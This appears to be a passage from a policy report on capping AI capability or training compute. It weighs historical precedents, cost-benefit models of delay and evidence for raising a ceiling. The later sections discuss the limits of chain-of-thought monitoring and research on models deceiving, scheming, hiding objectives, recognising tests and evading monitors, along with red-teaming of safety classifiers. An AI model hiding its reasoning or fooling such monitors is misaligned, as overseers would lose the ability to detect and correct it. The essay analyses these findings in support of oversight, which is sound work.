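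The first two figures defined a supercomputer for export purposes, and those from 1996 to 2002 applied to countries such as China and Russia. Even allowing for that change, the limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year. By 2004, ordinary new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the 1996 limit for military buyers.

Some machines reached weapons laboratories illegally. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute without a license. The institute later returned it. US officials were supposed to visit buyers after delivery, but China allowed no such visits until 1998. By January 2002, about 700 inspections were overdue.

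Buyers could also legally get around the limit by connecting many permitted computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that people had used ordinary parts to build clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit on a single machine was 28,000. GAO called the controls ineffective, although it noted that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

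MTOPS was also a poor measure because it described a machine's raw speed, which could differ greatly from its performance on a particular task. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old formula could overstate cheap machines' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The new formula gives a weight of 0.9 to vector computers, specialized machines that were especially useful for weapons research, and a weight of 0.3 to others. A vector machine therefore reached the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops at about 0.83 teraflops, and an ordinary one at 2.5. The Bureau chose that limit partly because China already had clusters of comparable power.

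Some of the increases in the limits may not have been necessary. GAO's *Export Controls* summarizes a 1998 GAO study, which suggested that countries such as China and Russia could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from suppliers outside the United States. American manufacturers reported no lost sales to foreign competitors there. Stricter limits might also have cost little, since China bought only about 3% of US exports of computers and components in 2004. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that GAO criticized the government for raising the limits because faster machines were widely available, without properly assessing how those machines would benefit foreign militaries. By contrast, regulators let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from airports as evidence of safety grew.

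The limits still exist, but regulators raise them as commercial hardware improves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that the limit rose to 70 weighted teraflops because large commercial servers were approaching the old one. The participating countries expected the new limit to allow for "a few years' growth".

This is the closest precedent for a cap on training compute. Both use a count of arithmetic operations as a proxy for a danger that also depends on many other things, and people can get around both by combining small machines. The United States briefly applied a similar limit to AI itself. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes a January 2025 export rule, no longer in effect, that set an adjustable compute threshold for AI models. Unlike the limits on computers, which officials raised to avoid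 restricting ordinary products, a compute cap that preserves an inability argument has to fall as algorithms improve.

### Exported encryption

During the 1990s the United States generally allowed companies to export mass-market encryption software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits, because officials wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but an attacker who knows the method can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the work.

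Key length is very easy to check, because officials can read it from a product's design. But the limit weakened products that people used to protect themselves. Software companies produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, and some Americans used the weak version too. In 1995 a French student broke one of the 40-bit keys in Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations. By 1997 a student at Berkeley could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 machines.

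Officials gradually allowed 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It could test about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

People outside the United States could buy strong encryption from foreign companies, and programmers could write it from published mathematics. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as printed books, which US export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

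In January 2000 the US government dropped the key-length limit on exports of most retail encryption products, though it kept some licensing and review rules. Many websites' software still supported encryption weak enough for the old export rules in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could make those sites fall back on it.

Limits on AI hacking ability could also hurt defenders, though less directly, because a ceiling would deny them a better tool without deliberately weakening the one they have. Frontier AI is also much harder to reproduce than encryption. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program on a home computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a large data center. This makes a limit easier to enforce, but only until a model's weights become public.

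### Why some limits lasted

Four conditions favor a performance limit: a quantity that inspectors can measure, few producers, no easy substitute and slow technical progress.

| Limit | Measurement | Producers | Main way around it | Technical progress | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Possible, but relied on declarations | Five navies | Cruisers | Moderate | 14 years, with some cheating |
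| Nuclear tests | Disputed until 1988 | Two countries | Smaller tests | Slow | Since 1976 |
| Iranian enrichment | Very accurate | One country | Better centrifuges | Moderate | About three and a half years |
| Exported computers | Easy, but a poor guide to danger | Few, then many | Clusters | Very fast | Rarely more than a few years at one level |
| Exported encryption | Very easy | Anyone who could program | Foreign and free software | Fast | Less than ten years |
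| AI training compute | Possible with access to records and chips | Few at the frontier | Better algorithms, post-training and distillation | Very fast | Not tried |
| AI capability | Difficult | Few at the frontier | Skills the tests miss | Very fast | Not tried |

Good measurement was not enough to make a limit last. Key length was the easiest quantity to measure, yet its limit failed, while the limit on nuclear tests survived years of argument about measurement. The number of producers and the availability of substitutes seem to have mattered more. Only a government could conduct a large nuclear test, and many small tests could not fully replace one. Neither condition held for encryption, and buyers could soon use clusters instead of a single fast computer.

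Technical progress weakened limits most when they applied to an ingredient, such as computer speed. Better software made a computer of a given speed more useful for weapons research, and a cap on training compute has the same weakness. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests didn't need updating, because an explosion of that size was just as powerful in 1990 as in 1976. This favors capping AI capability directly, though it is hard to measure. A compute cap would need support from other limits, as the 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment did in Iran.

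The four conditions do not include the parties' willingness to continue. Japan ended the naval treaty and the United States left the Iran agreement, although the capped quantities were still measurable and the producers still few. The test limit was easier to keep because it let both countries keep testing and did not affect their existing weapons. A ceiling just above today's AI models would have some of the same appeal, since companies could keep selling what they already have. A ceiling that required them to withdraw models would be much harder to sustain.

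These cases offer little support for plans to tighten a limit once it is in force. The 1936 attempt to reduce battleship guns from 16 inches to 14 failed when Japan refused to join, and the limits on exported computers and encryption only became looser. Governments that want an AI compute cap to fall every year should therefore write the reductions into the original agreement, while all the parties still support the agreement.

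## Weighing the benefits a ceiling gives up

A ceiling delays whatever good the forbidden models would have done. People would keep existing models and could use them far more widely than they do now. The benefit lost is therefore the difference between the good that stronger models would do and the good that existing ones still could, for as long as the ceiling lasts.

### What people lose and what they keep

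The largest loss is probably in medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A ceiling would postpone those cures, though for less time than the ceiling lasts if existing models can do part of the research. New treatments must also go through long clinical trials, so many would arrive slowly even without a ceiling.

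Giving up better tools for defending against cyberattacks matters less if the ceiling also limits attackers, and more if attackers can get stronger models elsewhere.

Some safety research also needs stronger models. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. But Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety research, and compares such research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A ceiling would therefore hold back safety research less now than it would have three years ago.

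The economic growth lost to a ceiling could be trivial or very large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths, in which output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, but gives no probabilities for them. On the first path, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth, so a year's delay would hardly matter. On the third, growth reaches 15% a year, and a one-year delay would leave output in 2030 about 11% lower.

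In this model, AI's contribution depends mainly on how many tasks it can help with, how much it improves each one, and how widely people use it for them. A ceiling limits the first two factors but not adoption. Suppose existing models could help with 20% of all work and cut its cost by a quarter, but businesses use them for only a quarter of that work. AI then saves 1.25% of total costs (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25), and full adoption would save 5%. With these invented numbers, three quarters of the value of existing models is still unrealized and could be gained under a ceiling. Full adoption would give more than the first path and less than the second, so the ceiling would give up a lot only if AI was heading for something like the third.

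The value people get from AI today also looks small beside the larger scenarios. In the blog post *What AI is actually worth*, stevenc81 cites a survey-based estimate that existing AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, or about 0.6% of US output.

A ban on autonomous AI would give up more benefits than a ceiling that left today's agents in use. RAND estimates that an economy with AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster, on average, between 2025 and 2045 than one that kept AI as a strictly assistive tool. The estimate assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so it measures the growth a ban would give up if all goes well.

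### The break-even rule

A ceiling is worth having if

p × L > B × D,

where p is the probability of catastrophe that the ceiling removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, B is the benefit forgone each year, and D is the delay in years.

Risk counts toward p only if the ceiling removes it permanently. If developers build the same model a year later with the same safeguards, they have postponed the danger without reducing it. To reduce it, the ceiling has to give researchers time to make the model safer or governments time to prepare for it. Any danger the ceiling creates, such as a rival state taking the lead or a sudden jump in capability when the limit is lifted, must be subtracted from p.

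The simplest version of the rule counts people now alive. About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose the delayed AI would have prevented all of these deaths, and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. A one-year delay then breaks even if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points, and a five-year delay breaks even at about 3.75 points.

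How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the risk starts at 10% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the first year removes 1 percentage point, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. The fourth removes only 0.73, so it would be better to stop waiting after three years. If research removed only a twentieth each year, the first year would remove 0.5 points, and even that year would not be worth waiting.

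Other assumptions change the threshold a great deal.

| Assumption | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe needed per year of delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death, and the catastrophe kills everyone | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI would give each person who dies ten more years, and the catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person | 0.19 points |
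| The catastrophe kills half of all people | 1.5 points |
| The catastrophe kills 1% of all people | 75 points |
| The catastrophe also prevents the lives of 100 times as many future people | 0.007 points |

Each row after the first changes only the listed assumption. The second and third rows are probably more realistic than the first, because no AI could end all deaths as soon as it was built.

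The fifth row is a problem for broad ceilings. A biological attack that killed 80 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but preventing it would not justify giving up a technology that could end all other deaths. Safeguards, or a ceiling only on AI's ability to help with such attacks, would make more sense if developers could still improve AI for medicine. A ceiling on all frontier AI is easiest to justify by the risk that we lose control of it, which could kill everyone.

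Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how much risk a delay could remove. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a regulator limits the monthly risk and allows at most a year's delay, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then carries out the development it had postponed. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and this reduction is almost 90 times what a year's delay needs to break even.

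Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. The five-year loss could be as low as 4.1% if safety research is as productive as AI Futures Project's judgments imply. If the research is less than about 57% as productive, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Customers would lose less at first under a capability ceiling, because they could keep using existing models.

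### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Korinek's coauthors, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, the model implies that people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

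How long people should use the AI depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, they should use it for 40 years if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. They would become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a maximum however rich people become, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. At a risk of 2% a year, they should not use the AI at all in either case. Jones describes the 1% and 2% figures as "completely made up".

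The second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the start and lets AI lengthen lives. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
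| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth does not justify much risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people would then be risking their lives for more years of life. How much a ceiling gives up therefore depends more on medicine than on growth.

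This model compares using AI now with never using it, so its percentages are far too high to apply to a temporary ceiling. On the same numbers, with γ = 2 and a low initial risk, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points when AI brings only growth, or by about 0.65 points when AI also halves the death rate. The second figure is close to the 0.75 points from simply counting deaths.

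Jones also finds that caring about future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only growth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the future is given more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because refusing AI would deny longer lives to everyone who comes later. But a ceiling that is eventually lifted denies longer lives only to people who die while it lasts, whereas extinction would deny them to everyone. Concern for future generations is therefore a strong argument for a temporary ceiling, and possibly a strong one against a permanent ceiling.

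Houlden (2024) adds safety research and the option of waiting, which Jones leaves out, in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper. In Houlden's examples, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and a six-month pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only when the value of extra consumption falls slowly as consumption rises, and either the future counts heavily or the pause achieves the larger reduction. This version assumes that AI does not lengthen lives.

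### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases expected lifespan if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies, so x must be below 97%. If AI extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

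These limits also compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of Bostrom's results:

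| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom also tries versions in which people discount the future, expect a better quality of life after superintelligence, or value extra years less as their lives get longer. These changes move the best date, but rarely put it decades away unless the initial risk is very high.

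The shorter delays depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most people are far from old age. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. This overcorrects, because death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

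The paper advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Safety research is most productive during that pause. This advice is almost the opposite of an inability ceiling. But in Bostrom's model the catastrophe can happen only at launch. A real developer would have to keep the finished system secure and under control throughout the pause, and arguments that it could do so are not yet reliable.

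Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move development into secret military programs, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. The paper does not recommend a particular policy.

Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object mainly to what it counts as valuable. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit argued that people want things that years of healthy life do not capture, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Another commenter thought that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that a view limited to existing people might be one part of a more plausible view, but he did not endorse it as the whole.

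In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. That doubt is a guess, but a survey could test it.

### How long a delay is worth accepting

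Besides the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, Amodei gives two reasons not to stop AI development: the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but also thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. By the simplest break-even rule, that delay would need to remove only 0.75 to 1.5 points of risk to break even. Amodei's reasons therefore count more against an indefinite halt than against a ceiling that lasts a year or two.

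Supporters of a longer halt think the remaining risk is high enough to justify years of delay. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that even five years might be too short. A five-year delay would break even by removing a twentieth of the total risk if that risk is 75%, as in Gan's scenario, but it would have to remove three quarters if the total risk is 5%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, though any such estimate is very speculative.

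Governments might reach a similar conclusion from self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race to superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Even a country sure of winning would lose on average by racing if it thought a catastrophe was more than 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory was good (0.85/0.15).

People who doubt the risk can reply that if the chance of extinction is only 0.1%, even a ceiling that removed all of it would not be worth a delay of more than seven weeks under the simplest rule. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, similarly finds that at a risk of 0.1% it is best to spend nothing on reducing it. At 1%, the best amount is 15.8% of US output every year for a decade, even ignoring future generations. Across 10 million simulations with risks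 between 0% and 2%, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

These results are so sensitive because policymakers value lives highly. American policymakers usually use a figure of about $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. It is fair to doubt these estimates, since they are opinions about something that has never happened.

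Some people doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to kill everyone. They should also expect fewer benefits from it, since AI too weak to escape human control is unlikely to cure most diseases within a decade. If they are right, a ceiling would prevent little harm but also give up little benefit. A ceiling would needlessly give up the most if AI turned out to be both extremely powerful and easy to make safe.

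### Who bears the cost

People who are old or seriously ill would lose the most from a ceiling. A healthy 30-year-old can probably wait five years for a cure, but many 85-year-olds would die before then. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch, although some would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake.

Investors also have a lot at stake. Import AI (2026) reports that US spending on computing power for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Investors would get some of this back as more people used existing models, but those counting on much stronger ones could lose heavily. Still, at $10 million per life, $219 billion is worth about 22,000 lives, so reducing every American's chance of death by less than 0.01 percentage points would be worth as much.

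A ceiling that kept the economy off the most extreme path that Korinek and colleagues consider would protect office and professional workers but deny other workers higher wages. On that path, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed by 2030, and wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher.

The effect on poorer countries is harder to predict. Many have been growing faster than rich ones, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers whether AI could stop them from catching up. If most of the gains would go to the countries that build AI, a ceiling might keep the gap from widening. But poorer countries also have the most to gain from cheaper medicine and faster growth. Jones and Bostrom both conclude that poor people should be willing to accept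 more risk than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them and they have less to lose. This assumes they would share in the benefits, though extinction would affect them even if they didn't.

Governments could reduce the loss to patients by exempting specialized medical models, as the MIRI draft would allow. They could also make investors pay for some of the safety work. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research, which might also shorten the delay.

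## Deciding when to raise the ceiling

If a ceiling is temporary, someone eventually has to decide that it is safe to raise it. Regulators might do so because they learn that the danger begins at a higher level than they feared, or because they find a better way to manage it. The US government has raised safety limits for both reasons. It relaxed its limits on recombinant DNA research after experiments showed less risk than scientists had expected, and it let twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports once engines became reliable enough.

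### Twin-engine airliners

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it should then land soon in case the other fails. US rules therefore kept these airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. In 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration began letting airlines fly certain aircraft beyond this limit, under close monitoring (FAA, 2003).

How far an aircraft may fly depends on how often its engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* airworthiness standard normally requires aircraft of the same type and engine to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. Their shutdown rate, averaged over the past 12 months, must also be low enough. Defense Daily calculates that the strictest rate means one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights. The table extends this calculation to the other rates and to the failure of both engines.

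| Maximum flying time to an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Eight-hour flights per shutdown | Flights per failure of both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1,250 | 13 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 3,100 | 52 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 6,200 | 160 million |

The last column assumes that the engines fail independently and that the first failure always happens at the farthest point from an airport. The permitted distance doubled between the first row and the last, while the risk of losing both engines fell twelvefold under these assumptions.

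The FAA could estimate how likely aircraft were to lose both engines by counting shutdowns of a single engine, without waiting for double failures. Single shutdowns are rarely disastrous and are frequent enough to measure. An aircraft that barely met the 180-minute standard would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak, and the pilots glided it to the Azores. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) also covers running out of fuel, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure, which better engines do not prevent.

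A manufacturer can also get approval before an aircraft has a service record. It must show that it has corrected relevant problems from its earlier aircraft, test the engine and take it apart afterwards, and fly the longest diversions with one engine off. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with approval to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. Early approval is the more useful precedent for AI because developers replace their models every few months. But aircraft engineers understand why engines fail much better than AI researchers understand why models misbehave.

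### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different species. In the 1970s, some feared that bacteria carrying the genes of a tumor virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the guidelines banned the potentially most dangerous experiments and set four levels of precautions for others, from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to ultrasecure laboratories (P4).

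The NIH then tested one of the feared cases directly. In a P4 laboratory, researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They chose polyoma because even a tiny dose infects mice and is easy to detect. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had also concluded that laboratory work was very unlikely to make K-12, the most commonly used strain, cause epidemics.

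According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), an advisory committee judged such evidence, discussing each proposed change and any public comments in open session before the NIH director decided. In December 1978 the committee gained 14 members, including six who were not biologists. Fredrickson, the NIH's director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the first major revision of the guidelines took a long time. Smaller changes followed every few months. In January 1980 the NIH reduced the physical precautions for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used.

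The polyoma experiment was informative because researchers deliberately created a bad case in a place where they could contain it. But it involved only one virus, and the 1980 change was similarly narrow, covering only a familiar strain of bacteria. The NIH was also in an awkward position because it funded much of the research it regulated.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be to show that the dangerous-capability threshold is higher than regulators thought. Suppose a ceiling excludes models that score above a certain level on virology tests, and a large trial then finds that novices with such a model do no better in the laboratory than novices with internet search. Regulators could raise that ceiling and still rely on an inability argument. They would need some other reason to trust a model above the real threshold.

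### Pachocki's milestone

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a first limit that would stand until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of planned misbehavior. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, adds that developers would agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims.

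The method depends on how developers train reasoning models. They reward the model for its final answer and leave the reasoning alone, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

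- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to train many of those messages to be acceptable, and this training may also affect the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models solve harder problems without writing anything down.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) further supports the last point by collecting results that show models with lower pretraining loss can do more without written reasoning. A limit on loss might therefore help preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but not reliably, because changes to a model's design can also let it do more reasoning internally. The online commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* criticizes Pachocki's essay for not discussing such changes.

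These findings suggest a more precise milestone, which is when a model can plan a serious attack without writing the plan down. Until then, the developer could make an inability argument about secret planning, even if the model was capable of the attack itself. After that, the developer would need a monitor that worked without written reasoning. The same post calls for every leading developer to publish how long a task its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

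Pachocki hopes that researchers can build one partly by training monitors on the model's internal activity. He expects AI to speed up alignment research, but not enough to keep up with pretraining at full acceleration (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). He also predicts that alignment checks will become harder to run as models get better at recognizing tests.

A ceiling might delay the evidence needed to raise it. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually come with general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only when developers built reasoning models. Still, researchers have a lot to learn about existing models, and it would be strange to build stronger ones mainly to find out how to monitor them.

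### Evidence for going beyond inability

Several kinds of research could provide part of the case for a higher ceiling.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Their work could support a higher ceiling if it predicted behavior that ordinary tests had missed. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified internal patterns associated with traits such as flattery and used them to predict which training data would make a model show more of each trait. They worked with models of only seven and eight billion parameters and had to choose the traits in advance.

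Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a similar approach to detect lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With the detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defense. If 100 of a company's 100 million conversations involved dangerous deception, the detector would catch nearly all of them, but it would also raise about a million false alarms.

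Auditing a model with a planted flaw tests the auditors as well as the model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. An outside auditor should therefore have much more access to a model than a customer has.

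*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. An AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model from outside, although interpretability tools sometimes helped. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model, and was lower when they had trained the model harder not to confess. If auditors found all of 59 planted flaws, regulators could be 95% confident that they would find at least 95% of similar ones, though flaws that arose naturally might not be similar.

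Regulators would also want alignment methods that keep working across model generations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, which fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The training worked about as well on o4-mini. But it also made the models more likely to recognize that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement.

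The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but his essay gives no measurement that outsiders could check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees who used a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. A good result on short tasks was evidently not enough to predict behavior on long ones.

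The best-tested evidence concerns safeguards against misuse. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited outsiders to defeat filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single technique that worked on most of the forbidden questions. If attackers' chance of success is the same in every hour, we can be 95% confident that they need at least 1,000 hours on average. One participant found such a technique in a later public test that took about 3,700 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, reports that a version that needs much less compute gave strong protection in 1,700 hours of attacks.

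Those tests could not reveal gaps in coverage, such as Anthropic's failure to filter contractors' chats. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the whole system, including accounts that the company trusts. If the system passed that inspection, the evidence might be good enough to raise a capability ceiling set to prevent misuse by ordinary customers. It would do little to justify raising one set to guard against someone who stole the weights or a misaligned model used inside the company.

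The evidence on loss of control is still too weak to replace an inability argument. Pachocki thinks nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will generalize from training to new situations, and he doubts anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that checking alignment by experiment may be even more important than the alignment methods themselves.

### No record of catastrophes

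The experiments are hard to interpret because regulators cannot count catastrophes the way they count engine shutdowns. They would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, at 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 0.1%.

Testers can count failures less serious than a catastrophe, such as an agent using a computer without permission. Suppose this happens in one task out of 10,000, monitoring misses 1% of the cases, and one missed case in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. A company whose agents perform 100 million tasks a year would then have about a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year. Testers can estimate how often agents break the rules, and they can measure how often monitoring misses planted cases. But the share of missed cases that end in catastrophe is mostly a guess.

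Multiplying the figures also assumes that the failures are independent. An engine is no more likely to fail when the nearest airport is far away, but a misaligned model might behave well until monitoring was weak and it could do a lot of damage. Many copies of the model might also fail in the same way at the same time. Good results on small failures are therefore necessary for raising a ceiling, but they cannot prove that a catastrophe is unlikely. Bad results are a clear reason not to proceed.

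Regulators must also decide whether to approve a stronger model based on evidence from weaker ones. A monitor might catch every planted attack by today's best model but miss attacks by a stronger model that understands how the monitor works.

The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring forecasts. Before training a new model, the developer would forecast how often the model would break rules, how long a task it could do without written reasoning, and how many planted flaws auditors would find. If these forecasts were accurate for several generations of models, the regulator would have some reason to trust the next one. A sudden change in ability could still make a forecast wrong, so the regulator should allow only a small increase in capability and test the new model again before anyone relies on it.

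### A procedure for raising the ceiling

The developer should be the one to propose an increase, because it has the most information and wants permission. It would ask for a specific new limit and argue either that the danger is farther away than regulators had thought or that better safeguards justify the change. An outside team with full access would check the evidence, and a second team would write a risk case against the increase.

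A panel would then hear both sides. Like the NIH committee, it should include people from outside the field and meet in public, except when discussing dangerous details. A named official at an agency that neither funds nor promotes AI would decide and publish the reasons, along with any dissent from the panel.

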